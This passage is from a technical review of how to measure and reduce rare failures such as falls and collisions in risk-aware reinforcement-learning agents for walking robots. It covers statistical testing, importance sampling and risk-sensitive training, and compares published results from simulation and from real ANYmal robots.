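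The interquartile mean can hide a bad training run, so it needs care in a study of risk. It drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so that one outlier can't decide a comparison. If eight training runs gave failure rates of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 30%, the plain average would be 5.25% and the interquartile mean 1.75%. The discarded 30% policy may be the most important result in the study. A performance profile includes that run because it shows the share of runs that scored above each threshold. In this example, it would show that one run in eight produced a policy that falls in more than 10% of its episodes.

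### Stopping a comparison early

An experimenter who checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as the gap looks significant will too often report a difference that doesn't exist, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. *Sequential tests* account for this repeated checking. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one called STEP, which compares two success rates and needs fewer trials when the gap is large. Snyder and colleagues later introduced N-SCORE, which works with any score with fixed limits, such as a return rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

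N-SCORE resembles a series of bets that the new policy is better than the old one. The bettor starts with X = 1. After each pair of trials, in which the new policy scores r₁ and the old one r₀, X changes according to

$$X_{n+1}=\left[1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\right]X_n$$

The stake ξ, between 0 and 1, may depend on earlier trials but not on the current one. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, whatever the stake. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of X ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and report an improvement, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

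Snyder and colleagues needed only 12 trials per policy on MuJoCo's Hopper to show that a policy trained with PPO beat one trained with DDPG, an older algorithm. The PPO policy's average return was about 2,800, and the DDPG policy's was about 1,100. Because they tested frozen policies after training, the result shows that one trained policy is better than another, but not that PPO is better than DDPG in general.

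Graded scores often need fewer trials than pass-or-fail scores. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but 18 with a continuous score. For walking robots, though, a graded score may measure something other than the failure rate. The two walkers that fell in 5% and 40% of their episodes had the same average time upright, so comparing those averages would not show which one falls more, however many trials were run.

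Scoring each episode as 1 for no fall and 0 for a fall still compares failure rates, as it should, but loses most of the saving in episodes. With failure rates of 4.8% and 6.2%, and the best fixed stake, N-SCORE would need about 3,200 pairs of episodes on average, while a fixed-size test of the same one-sided claim needs about 3,300. N-SCORE saves more when the gap is larger than the experimenter assumed. If the rates were 5% and 20%, it would stop after about 56 pairs.

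### Finding falls that random tests miss

Once failures are rare enough, measuring their rate by random testing takes more episodes than training. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) demonstrated this with a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo that controlled 21 joint movements and earned reward for staying on its feet. Each episode began from a different standing pose and lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the humanoid was counted as having fallen if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a test as long as training would have had a 6 or 7% chance of recording no falls.

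A network trained to predict which starting poses lead to a fall can reduce the number of trials needed, because testing can focus on those poses. Training the network takes many examples of falls, however, and the finished agent rarely falls. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained it on data from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often. These data were already available from the agent's training, so collecting them required no extra trials.

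Their *failure predictor* estimates the probability of a fall from three inputs: the starting pose, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training algorithm was adding to the actions. They fitted it to the last 200,000 training episodes, leaving out the early period when the agent fell constantly. For each new pose, the predictor finds the 32 most similar poses in the data and takes a weighted average of their outcomes. If none of them is very similar, the prediction moves towards 50%, so unfamiliar poses count as risky.

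To search for a fall, the experimenter draws 10,000 random poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new poses until the agent falls. Evaluating the predictor takes little computation compared with simulating an episode. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one fall, for five separately evaluated agents.

| How the test chooses poses | Lowest of five agents | Median | Highest |
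|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| Poses that caused falls in training, most recent first | 9,000 | 10,000 | 220,000 |
| With the failure predictor | 19 | 33 | 56 |

The median computing time for a search dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Replaying old failures was also much faster than random testing for most agents. One agent no longer fell from any of the poses that had made it fall in training, but it could still fall from others, so the search had to continue at random.

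The first row also shows that failure rates can vary widely between training runs. The safest of the five agents fell a third as often as the least safe, even though Uesato and colleagues had already picked the most reliable version of each.

### Importance sampling

A fall after 33 episodes proves that the agent can fall but not how often it does, because the test deliberately chose bad poses. *Importance sampling* corrects for this choice by reweighting the episodes, as CeSoR does during training. Let p(x) be the probability of starting pose x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the test. If Cₜ is 1 when episode t ends in a fall and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

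$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\,C_t$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true rate on average over many repeated tests. To see why, let f(x) be the probability of a fall from pose x. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat P]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,f(x)$$

The test probabilities cancel, leaving the failure rate in normal use. This works for any q that assigns nonzero probability to every pose from which the agent could fall.

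Suppose a robot starts 1% of its episodes in an awkward pose and falls in a tenth of those, but never falls from an ordinary pose. Its failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random episodes would contain one fall on average. If half of the 1,000 episodes start from awkward poses instead, there will be about 50 falls. Each fall is given a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 to correct for the oversampling. The estimated failure rate is still 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%, but it is based on about 50 falls instead of one.

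Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate is most precise when q is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Risky poses should be tested more often, but less than in proportion to their risk, because the outcome from any pose is partly random. Since f is unknown, they use the predictor instead. The algorithm draws a random pose, accepts it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and runs the agent only from accepted poses. It divides each fall by that pose's acceptance probability, averages over all the runs, and multiplies the result by the overall acceptance rate, which it can estimate without running the agent.

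A predictor trained on clumsy early agents will overestimate the finished agent's risk, perhaps a thousandfold. If it does so by the same factor for every pose, the factor cancels out of this procedure's estimate, so the predictor only has to get the relative risk of different poses roughly right.

For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 510,000 episodes, which would contain about 4.6 falls on average. On a driving task, the figures were 750 and 11,000. The 34-fold reduction on the humanoid is far smaller than the 3,100-fold reduction in the search for a single fall, because a search can stop at the first weakness it finds, while an estimate has to cover all of them. An estimate within a factor of three can distinguish a robot that falls once in 100,000 episodes from one that falls once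 in 5,000, but it can't separate failure rates of 4.8% and 6.2%.

Such an estimate can be used to choose which version of an agent to keep. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions saved during one training run. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 had not fallen once, so the test could not rank them. Using importance sampling led to a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability also rose and fell during training, so keeping the last version would have been a poor strategy.

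### When the estimate misses a kind of fall

The method depends on old and new agents failing in related ways. If the finished agent falls from poses that its earlier versions handled well, the predictor will rate those poses as safe and the test will rarely include them. The estimate is still unbiased, but that only means it is correct on average over many repeated tests. A single test can miss these failures and underestimate the failure rate.

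In the example with awkward poses, suppose the robot also falls from 0.1% of ordinary poses. Ordinary poses are so common that this doubles the true failure rate to about 0.2%. The test's 500 ordinary episodes would produce 0.5 falls on average. About 61% of tests would therefore record no falls from ordinary poses and give an estimated failure rate of about 0.1%. Most of the others would record one, with a weight of 1.98, and give an estimate of about 0.3%. The average over many tests is correct, but most tests give about half the true rate.

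Uesato and colleagues argue that their humanoid results rule out a large gap of this kind, since the estimates would have varied wildly if some failures had been badly neglected. They could check this because they had also run 20 million random episodes to establish the true rate. An engineer who needs importance sampling would not normally know the true rate.

A risk-aware agent's failures may be difficult to predict from those of its earlier versions. Under CeSoR, for example, an agent becomes more cautious during training. An early version might trip while running, whereas the finished agent might walk slowly and lose its balance when it hesitates on a slope. A predictor trained on the early falls would then identify the wrong situations as risky.

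### Steering the whole episode

Uesato and colleagues' test controls only the starting pose, but a walking robot may start well and then meet a push, a slippery patch and a sensor error in quick succession. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces APE, which trains an adversary to alter the environment's randomness at every step so that dangerous events become more likely. APE corrects for this using the ratio of each step's normal probability to its probability under the adversary.

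In a simulated left turn across traffic, the true crash rate was 1.7 in a million. Under the adversary, 75% of episodes ended in a crash, and the estimate settled after about 1,000 episodes. Random testing would need nearly 1.8 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one crash. However, the estimates from five repetitions had a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, larger than the true rate. On an easier task, landing a simulated spacecraft that failed 0.13% of the time, APE's overall error was three times that of random testing.

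In the driving task from the same experiments, a rival method produced more crashes than APE but estimated a crash rate close to zero in all five repetitions. Xu and colleagues suspect that the method concentrated on only some of the ways to crash. Agreement between repeated estimates therefore doesn't prove that they are accurate.

Steering every step also makes the weights unstable, because the weight of an episode is the product of all its step ratios. If every ratio is 1.01 in one 1,000-step episode and 0.99 in another, their weights are about 21,000 and 0.00004, so a single episode can dominate the result. This is a serious obstacle for walking tests, which often last hundreds of steps.

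Corso and colleagues tackled the problem of overlooked failures by training several adversaries at once. Their test case was a controller balancing a pendulum, which random pushes could topple to the left or the right about twice in 100,000 episodes. With 50,000 episodes, a single adversary underestimated the failure rate by 51%, roughly what one would expect if it had found only one of the two directions. Two adversaries specialised in different directions, and the average error fell to 10%. To combine their episodes, the method uses the weight

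$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}q_m(x)}$$

where M is the number of adversaries and q_m(x) is the probability of episode x under adversary m. An episode that one adversary almost never produces doesn't get an enormous weight as long as another produces it often. In Corso and colleagues' early trials, the approach failed when the adversary had many quantities to control at each step, which would be the normal situation for a legged robot on rough ground.

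Later work has concentrated on these two difficulties. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) addresses separate kinds of failure. It uses a neural network to convert simple random numbers into test conditions, and it searches over the random numbers because samples there are less likely to be wasted between two failure regions. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds simplified sampling distributions for problems with many variables. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) estimates failure probabilities for whole sets of starting states, which for a walking robot might be all the poses from which it can safely start walking.

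The danger can also come from the agent itself if its policy chooses actions partly at random. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's weights so that it produces a rare event more often, then corrects for the change. The paper tests this on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion, but not on walking robots.

### A four-legged robot that fails once in 2,800 episodes

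*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. At each step, the test could place one of 10,000 bumps or hollows near the robot. A network trained on earlier failures scored the risk of each, and the test usually favoured the risky ones when any scored high enough. It reserved a 1% share for a uniformly random choice, so that every bump and hollow remained possible. Failures included falls, hard collisions, getting stuck and running out of time.

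The original policy failed in 0.0358% of episodes, or about once in 2,800. He and colleagues then trained a specialist policy on difficult terrain and switched to it whenever the predicted risk was high. The combination failed in 0.0147% of episodes. Each figure comes from about 120,000 weighted episodes.

Ordinary testing with the same number of episodes would have produced about 43 failures for the original policy and 18 for the combination. Those counts are enough to show that the rates differ, but not to measure either rate precisely. On the risky terrain, the combination succeeded in 681 matched episodes where the original policy failed, and failed in 335 where the original policy succeeded. Comparing only the two overall rates would miss these new failures.

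Weighted episodes carry less information than their number suggests. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

where Wᵢ is the weight of episode i. It equals n if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. In a test with a real robot arm, He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials with an effective sample size of only 12.4. Their best policy had an estimated failure rate of 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%.

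The Go2 study used the same risk network to select the training terrain, decide when to switch policies and choose the test terrain, a weakness that the weights can't correct. If the network failed to recognise some kind of dangerous ground, the specialist would get little practice on it, the switch would come too late, and the test would seldom include it. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary random episodes and using the unweighted estimate if several of them end in failure. This at most doubles the number of test episodes and would reveal any common failure that the network misses, but both tests could still miss a rare one.

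## Do risk-aware agents fail less often than risk-agnostic ones?

Risk-aware agents sometimes fail less often, but few published comparisons count falls. Most report returns or the time an agent spends in a risky area. Many also compare agents that differ in more than the risk setting, since the risk-aware agent often has a new critic, a new training algorithm or both. Isolating the effect of the risk setting requires agents that are otherwise identical.

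### What a distributional critic adds on its own

Ma and colleagues compared DSAC without risk aversion to soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm it extends. They also compared TD3, another standard algorithm, with TD4, their version of TD3 with a distributional critic. All four agents maximise average return. The table gives the best test score of each training run, averaged over six runs.

| Task | SAC | DSAC | TD3 | TD4 |
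|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,634 | 4,138 | 3,814 | 4,034 |
| Walker2D | 5,361 | 5,624 | 5,364 | 5,797 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,148 | 15,725 | 12,149 | 13,396 |
| Ant | 6,387 | 7,729 | 5,224 | 5,791 |
| Humanoid | 6,547 | 8,673 | 6,119 | 7,256 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | −36 | 318 | −13 | 318 |

The distributional critic raised the score in all 12 comparisons. The most striking gain was on the obstacle course, which the DSAC and TD4 walkers finished and the SAC and TD3 walkers did not. Comparing a risk-averse DSAC with plain SAC on this course could therefore show a large drop in falls even if risk aversion had no effect.

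Ma and colleagues attribute part of DSAC's advantage to how it combines its two critics. SAC's critics predict only average returns, and SAC uses the lower average. DSAC takes the lower prediction at each quantile and then averages the results. If one critic predicts quantiles of 0 and 100 and the other predicts 40 and 60, SAC's method gives 50 and DSAC's gives 30. DSAC therefore gives an action a lower value when its critics predict different spreads of returns, which makes even a nominally risk-agnostic agent mildly cautious.

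A score of 318 on the obstacle course doesn't establish a low failure rate. Each run had about 600 tests of ten episodes each. A walker that falls in 20% of its episodes still finishes ten in a row about 11% of the time, so its best score over many tests would probably be perfect.

The advantage disappeared on a simulated ANYmal. Schneider and colleagues trained ten policies with each of three algorithms. Distributional PPO, with average return as its objective, reached a return of 27.6, against 27.9 for ordinary PPO and 21.1 for DSAC. The settings came from earlier work that tuned them for PPO, so the test may have been slightly unfair to distributional PPO. Because the two versions of PPO performed almost equally, a stronger base algorithm would be an unlikely explanation if distributional PPO behaves differently once it has a risk setting.

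### Changing only the attitude to risk

The 2025 journal version of the DSAC paper includes a comparison of this kind. Ma and colleagues trained one algorithm with six risk settings on two tasks, in which a moving dot or a simulated ant must reach a goal near a danger zone. They did five training runs per setting and tested each run on 100 episodes. The table leaves out one setting, which gives extra weight to both very good and very bad outcomes.

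| Setting | Dot, average return | Dot, worst tenth | Ant, average return | Ant, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −7.20 | −13.61 | −442 | −813 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | −7.13 | −11.04 | −427 | −776 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −7.35 | −10.80 | −920 | −1,623 |
| Wang, β = 0.75 | −7.12 | −11.28 | −384 | −651 |
| Average minus downside spread | −7.20 | −11.01 | −397 | −718 |

Caution works for the dot as the theory predicts. All four cautious settings improve the worst tenth of returns by 17 to 21% and barely change the average.

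The ant's results are harder to interpret because the Wang setting also improved the average return by 13%. Caution alone can't explain this gain. If the risk-agnostic ant had found the policy with the best average return, no other agent could have beaten it on that measure, except by chance or through small effects of discounting and the exploration bonus. The risk-agnostic ant therefore hadn't fully learned its task, and part of the Wang setting's advantage must come from better learning.

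The task also gives a risk-agnostic agent a strong reason to avoid danger. Each step at the centre of the zone carries a 10% chance of losing 200 points, an average loss of 20 points per step. The penalty for being far from the goal is smaller, at most about 14 points per step.

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani ran a similar comparison offline, with agents that learned only from recorded runs. Their algorithm, CODAC, has a distributional critic and lowers its predictions for actions that are rare in the recordings. They trained one version to maximise the average return and another to maximise CVaR at α = 0.1. They also tested CQL, which lowers its predictions in a similar way but has an ordinary critic, and ORAAC, the risk-averse agent that Urpí and colleagues introduced with the stochastic MuJoCo protocol. The table shows how many time steps each agent spent in the danger zone in total over 100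 test episodes.

| Agent | Objective | Dot, steps in danger | Ant, steps in danger | Ant, worst tenth of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Average | 93 | 1,854 | −1,887 |
| ORAAC | CVaR | 139 | 1,196 | −1,247 |
| CODAC | Average | 108 | 936 | −847 |
| CODAC | CVaR | 0 | 348 | −687 |

Changing only CODAC's objective cut the ant's time in danger by 63%, far more than the variation between its five training runs could explain. The dot stopped entering the danger zone altogether, although its training data came from a risk-agnostic agent that often crossed the zone. This is good evidence that a risk-averse objective can make agents avoid danger. The evidence that it improves returns is weaker, because the ant's worst-tenth scores differed by only 160 points between the two versions and varied by 150 to 309 points between runs.

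The base algorithm mattered at least as much as the risk-averse objective. Risk-averse CODAC spent 1,506 fewer steps in danger than CQL, and switching from CQL to risk-agnostic CODAC accounted for about 60% of that reduction. The same switch accounted for 87% of the improvement in the worst tenth of returns. ORAAC has a risk-averse objective, yet it spent more time in danger than risk-agnostic CODAC on both tasks.

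Both studies measured how well an agent avoids a marked area that it can walk around. Neither counted falls, so the results are better evidence about how agents choose a route than about how well they stay upright.

### Random penalties for speeding and leaning

On stochastic MuJoCo, where agents risk random penalties for running too fast or leaning too far, the same two versions of CODAC showed no clear difference in performance. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani used nine sets of recordings, which included the "medium" and "expert" data as well as "mixed" data covering everything the half-trained agent did while learning. The table gives CVaR at α = 0.1, with the spread across five training runs.

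| Recordings | CODAC, average objective | CODAC, CVaR objective |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | −42 ± 17 | −28 ± 60 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 149 ± 79 | 239 ± 59 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 123 ± 90 | 151 ± 133 |
| Hopper, medium | 953 ± 29 | 976 ± 272 |
| Hopper, mixed | 1,458 ± 21 | 1,450 ± 101 |
| Hopper, expert | 1,024 ± 46 | 986 ± 100 |
| Walker2D, medium | 1,159 ± 357 | 902 ± 492 |
| Walker2D, mixed | 106 ± 147 | 261 ± 231 |
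| Walker2D, expert | 2,035 ± 40 | 1,889 ± 29 |

The risk-averse version scored higher on five of the nine datasets. The risk-agnostic version did better on the expert Walker2D data, the only dataset where the gap clearly exceeds the variation between runs. Each policy had only ten test episodes, so its CVaR is the return of its worst episode.

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani suggest that CVaR estimates are noisier than estimates of the average, which may make training less stable. Their results fit this explanation, since the risk-averse version varied more between runs on seven of the nine datasets. The base algorithm again made a much bigger difference. On the expert Walker2D data, ORAAC's CVaR was 109, over 1,700 points below either version of CODAC.

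The weak results could also reflect how these agents apply CVaR. DSAC and CODAC apply it anew in each state, and Lim and Malik proved that this can miss the best policy for the whole episode. Moghimi and Ku therefore optimise the risk of the complete return, and report that their agents consistently outperform earlier risk-sensitive methods in both offline and online learning.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective either. Some of Moghimi and Ku's agents build on TD3 and always choose the same action in a given state. Moghimi and Ku note that random actions can hurt a risk-averse agent, so a gain over a method with a randomised policy may come from removing the randomness. A fairer test would compare the cautious settings of their algorithm with the same algorithm set to the plain average, which is a spectral risk measure with equal weights.

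Newer results don't fill the gap, because the RAMAC scores are on a different scale and Granados and Pacheco measure how well agents avoid noisy regions, not how well they avoid falls.

### One walking robot with different attitudes

Schneider and colleagues came closer to measuring failures. Their distributional PPO policy receives the risk parameter as an input, so they could make the same trained network more or less cautious and count how often an episode ended early. They tested it on simulated terrain, commanding the robots to walk forwards at 1 metre per second.

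More cautious settings led to fewer early terminations but larger errors in following the commanded velocity, while risk-seeking settings did the opposite. The simulation was deterministic during these tests, with no random pushes or sensor noise, so robots failed because of difficult terrain. Average return also tended to rise with caution. Schneider and colleagues suggest that risk-seeking robots kept trying manoeuvres that earned high rewards when they worked but often failed.

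All the settings share one network, so luck in training can't explain the differences between them. But each method was trained only once, and a network from another run might respond differently to the same parameter. The published confidence intervals cover variation between starting positions, not between training runs.

Schneider and colleagues also used ordinary PPO, which has no distributional critic, to train two policies with adjustable risk sensitivity. For one they scaled the reward for following the commanded velocity, and for the other they reweighted all the reward terms with the Wang formula. Both policies showed the same trade-off between early terminations and tracking errors as distributional PPO, but earned lower returns. The policy with reweighted terms did especially badly, with many early terminations and large velocity errors.

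Schneider and colleagues compared a risk-averse robot with a risk-seeking one on a simulated obstacle course, though they describe the runs without giving counts. The risk-averse robot descended steep stairs safely on every attempt, while the risk-seeking one usually fell. The risk-averse robot also refused to enter an 85-centimetre pit, where the risk-seeking one often crashed. But it refused to climb a 55-centimetre barrier that the risk-seeking robot usually got over.

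They did count outcomes on a real ANYmal, which they commanded to walk up two steps at 1.2 metres per second.

| Step | Setting | Refused | Tried and failed | Climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | Risk-averse | 2 (25%) | 4 (50%) | 2 (25%) |
| 27 cm | Risk-neutral | 1 (12.5%) | 6 (75%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| 27 cm | Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 (37.5%) | 5 (62.5%) |
| 41 cm | Risk-averse | 6 (85.7%) | 1 (14.3%) | 0 |
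| 41 cm | Risk-neutral | 0 | 7 (100%) | 0 |
| 41 cm | Risk-seeking | 0 | 7 (100%) | 0 |

I inferred the counts from the published percentages. Schneider and colleagues state that each setting had seven trials on the lower step and eight on the higher one, but the percentages fit only eight on the lower and seven on the higher, so they probably swapped the numbers. The sign of β is reversed in their table, but the descriptive labels fit the robot's behaviour, since it refused most often in the "averse" setting.

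On the lower step, the risk-seeking robot failed least often. Excluding refusals, it failed in three of eight attempts, against four of six for the risk-averse robot and six of seven for the risk-neutral one. The risk-averse robot hesitated before climbing, which may be a poor strategy on a step that needs momentum. With so few trials, these differences could easily be due to chance. If the risk-seeking and risk-neutral settings were equally good, a gap as large as the one between them would still appear about 31% of the time.

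The result on the higher step is much clearer. The risk-averse robot failed in one of seven trials and the risk-neutral robot failed in all seven, a difference that chance would produce in less than 1% of such tests. But the risk-averse robot avoided the other six failures only by stopping in front of the step, and no robot climbed it at any risk setting. Stopping is still useful, because the robot can then wait for new instructions, whereas a robot that falls may need repairs.

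Caution can also improve task success. In Zeng and Dixit's trials on grass, the most cautious policy completed more runs than the risk-agnostic one, although the difference could be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues, who reported up to seven times fewer failures in 2021, let the level of caution change while the agent acts.

### Practising more often in dangerous conditions

In a September 2026 study, Ovinnikov and colleagues at ANYbotics train a policy to maximise the ordinary average return with standard PPO. A separate distributional critic predicts danger, and its predictions determine which conditions the robot practises most. The team calls this method predictive safety curricula (PSC).

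The critic predicts 32 quantiles of a future safety cost, which counts excessive tilt, legs folded too close to the body, and contacts of the thighs or lower legs. PSC averages the two highest quantiles in each state and then averages over the episode to get a danger score. For each combination of terrain level and command, it calculates the priority

$$P=0.7\,\tilde S+0.2\,\tilde a+0.1\,\tilde u$$

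where S̃ is the recent danger score, ã is higher for levels the robot has not visited lately, and ũ is higher for levels with few episodes so far. All three are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. PSC picks a combination uniformly at random 30% of the time and in proportion to P otherwise. With only two combinations, whose priorities are 0.9 and 0.1, the more dangerous one would get 78% of the practice. PSC also saves random events from dangerous episodes, such as unusual friction or a push, and replays them.

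This partly resembles CVaR, which equals the average return when bad outcomes are made more likely. PSC makes bad conditions more likely during training and, unlike CeSoR, does not reweight the episodes to cancel the change. The policy therefore learns to maximise its average return in conditions that are harsher on average. However, it gives a fall no more weight than a risk-agnostic agent would under the same conditions.

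Ovinnikov and colleagues compared PSC with three other ways of choosing training conditions, using six training runs for each. The standard curriculum simply raises terrain difficulty as the robot improves. Prioritized level replay favours conditions where returns differ most from the critic's predictions, and the learning-progress curriculum favours those where returns are improving. The table gives failure rates for two terrain mixes in which difficult levels are more common than easy ones.

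| Terrain mix | Standard | Level replay | Learning progress | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder (v = 2) | 8.80% | 7.71% | 6.19% | 4.81% |
| Hardest (v = 3) | 10.93% | 9.24% | 7.19% | 6.69% |

In the harder mix, PSC's failure rate was 45% lower than the standard curriculum's, a large gap compared with the variation between training runs. It was 22% lower than that of learning progress, the next-best method (4.81% versus 6.19%), but this smaller gap could be due to chance. With the variation that Ovinnikov and colleagues observed, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 17 training runs per method. When all terrain levels were equally common, PSC's failure rate was only 0.16 percentage points lower than that of learning progress.

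PSC had the highest average success in all six test conditions, including three with doubled sensor noise. The six results are not independent, because every condition tested the same trained policies.

The two curricula also used very similar terrain. In the three pairs of runs that Ovinnikov and colleagues compared, reassigning about 4% of practice late in training to other terrain would have made the two terrain mixes identical. This difference may still matter if it is concentrated on rare hazards, but some of PSC's advantage could instead come from which events it replayed.

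Results on a simulated stair-climbing task were similar. Across three training runs per method, PSC succeeded in 88.5% of episodes on average, compared with 87.0% for learning progress and 86.7% for the standard curriculum. At the hardest setting, the rates were 62.5%, 59.9% and 57.8%, respectively. For use on the real robot, the company trains a second policy to imitate the first. After that step, PSC's lead over the standard curriculum shrank to about one percentage point, less than the variation between runs.

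### Does it help to look at the worst predictions?

Ovinnikov and colleagues tested PSC with several tail sizes, and with the critic's average prediction instead of its highest ones. The table gives success rates averaged over the six test conditions and six training runs.

| What sets the danger score | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest 1 of 32 predicted quantiles (α = 0.01) | 92.3% |
| Highest 2 (α = 0.05, the standard version) | 93.1% |
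| Highest 4 (α = 0.1) | 91.8% |
| Highest 7 (α = 0.2) | 91.3% |
| All 32 (plain average) | 90.4% |

The steady decline from two quantiles to 32 suggests that the tail contains useful information. The standard version also beat the plain average in five of the six matched training runs. It led by 2.7 points on average, but the lead varied so much between runs that chance would produce one this large about 8% of the time. Ovinnikov and colleagues also conclude that they cannot attribute the improvement to the tail alone.

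Part of the problem may be how danger was defined. The version that used the plain average improved from 90.4% to 91.2% when thigh and lower-leg contacts were removed from the safety cost. Frequent light contacts may have dominated its average and drawn practice away from more serious hazards.

The learning-progress curriculum, which doesn't predict danger, averaged about 92.3% in the same conditions. Only the standard version of PSC clearly exceeded this, so PSC's lead depends on the choice of α. If the company chose α = 0.05 after seeing these test results, the lead is probably somewhat overstated.

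Replacing the critic's predictions with the highest safety costs recorded in recent episodes gave a success rate of 91.4%. The critic could plausibly do better than these records because it can learn from similar situations on other terrain. It also identified danger fairly well. Torso collisions within the next two seconds were 6.9 times as common in the tenth of states it rated most dangerous as in all states. But the difference in success rates was again too variable to show whether the critic's predictions worked better than the recorded costs.

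### Fewer collisions on real robots

The hardware results are stronger. Ovinnikov and colleagues tested three trained policies per method on real ANYmal robots. The robots crossed a step 25 centimetres high and 40 centimetres deep 100 times with each policy, and people then marked the contacts in recordings of the trials.

| Per 100 crossings | Standard | Learning progress | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
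| Crossings with a lower-leg collision | 25.7 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| Foot scuffs | 31.0 | 14.3 | 29.0 |

PSC reduced the share of crossings with a lower-leg collision by 63% relative to learning progress and by 58% relative to the standard curriculum. It had the fewest such crossings in all three sets of matched training runs. This is more convincing than repeated trials with a single policy, although three runs per method is still few.

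Robots trained with PSC scuffed their feet twice as often as those trained with learning progress. The safety cost includes lower-leg contacts but not foot contacts, so Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that PSC shifted some of the contact from the lower leg to the foot. A scuff is usually less harmful than a blow to the lower leg, but PSC could also increase a more serious kind of failure if engineers forgot to include it in the cost.

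In 50 trials of climbing and descending a staircase, a policy trained with the standard curriculum had damaging collisions with its lower legs in 33. A policy trained with PSC had none, and it did not achieve this by walking more slowly, since the average speeds were practically the same. With 50 trials, the PSC policy's true collision rate could still be as high as about 6%, but that is far below the 66% observed for the standard policy. The PSC robot completed all 50 trials and the other completed 49, a difference too small to show that either fails to finish more often.

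## Should the level of caution be fixed or change as the agent acts?

Most of the agents compared so far kept one level of caution, and the best level differed between tasks. For example, α = 0.1 gave the highest worst-case returns for the moving dot but the lowest for the ant. A robot that crosses both flat floors and staircases might need a different level for each, so an agent that adjusts its own caution could in principle beat any fixed setting. One simulated comparison from 2025 supports this, but the evidence from the best-known study is weaker than it appears from its headline numbers.

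### The best α on a windy grid

Schubert and colleagues begin their case for a changing α with a small grid task. An agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it must reach a goal without falling into lava. Wind sometimes turns it. There is no time limit, so the agent can fail only by falling into the lava. The researchers calculated the value of each action for a light south wind, which turns the agent 25% of the time. They then tested about ten values of α in this wind and three others, with 100 episodes for each.

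| Wind in the test | Best α | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate | Gap | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light south, as in training | All equal | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 7% | 3 points | 7 points |
| Light north | 0.1 | 22% | 33% | 11 points | 14 points |
| Light east | 0.9 | 34% | 49% | 15 points | 15 points |

The results give no sign that α affected the failure rate. The last column shows how far apart the highest and lowest measured failure rates would typically be if all ten settings had the same true rate, and none of the observed gaps is larger. This comparison assumes that each setting faced its own random gusts. Schubert and colleagues take the variation in the best α, between 0.1 and 0.9, as evidence that no fixed value works everywhere, but chance alone could explain it. Reliably telling a failure rate of 22% from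 the north-wind average of 27% would take nearly 1,200 episodes per setting.

If the differences were real, they would be awkward for the method that the paper goes on to propose, which lowers α in unfamiliar situations. The north and east winds were both new to the agent, yet their best values lie at opposite ends of the scale. (The paper's text swaps these two values relative to its table, which doesn't affect the point.)

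### Unfamiliarity as a measure of risk

The method is called Automatic Risk Adaptation, or ARA. It sets α using *random network distillation*, a technique from research on exploration. Two neural networks receive the same state. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its output on the states that the agent visits. The second network becomes accurate on familiar states and stays inaccurate on rare ones, so its error measures unfamiliarity. With f as the fixed network and g as the learning one, ARA uses

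$$u=\frac{\lVert f(s)-g(s)\rVert^2}{\text{running average of this error}},\qquad \alpha=e^{-u}$$

A state with a typical error has u = 1 and therefore α = 0.37, so the agent rates actions there by roughly the worst third of predicted outcomes. Schubert and colleagues also tried two other formulas.

| Unfamiliarity u | ARA: e^(−u) | 1 − u | 1 − u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
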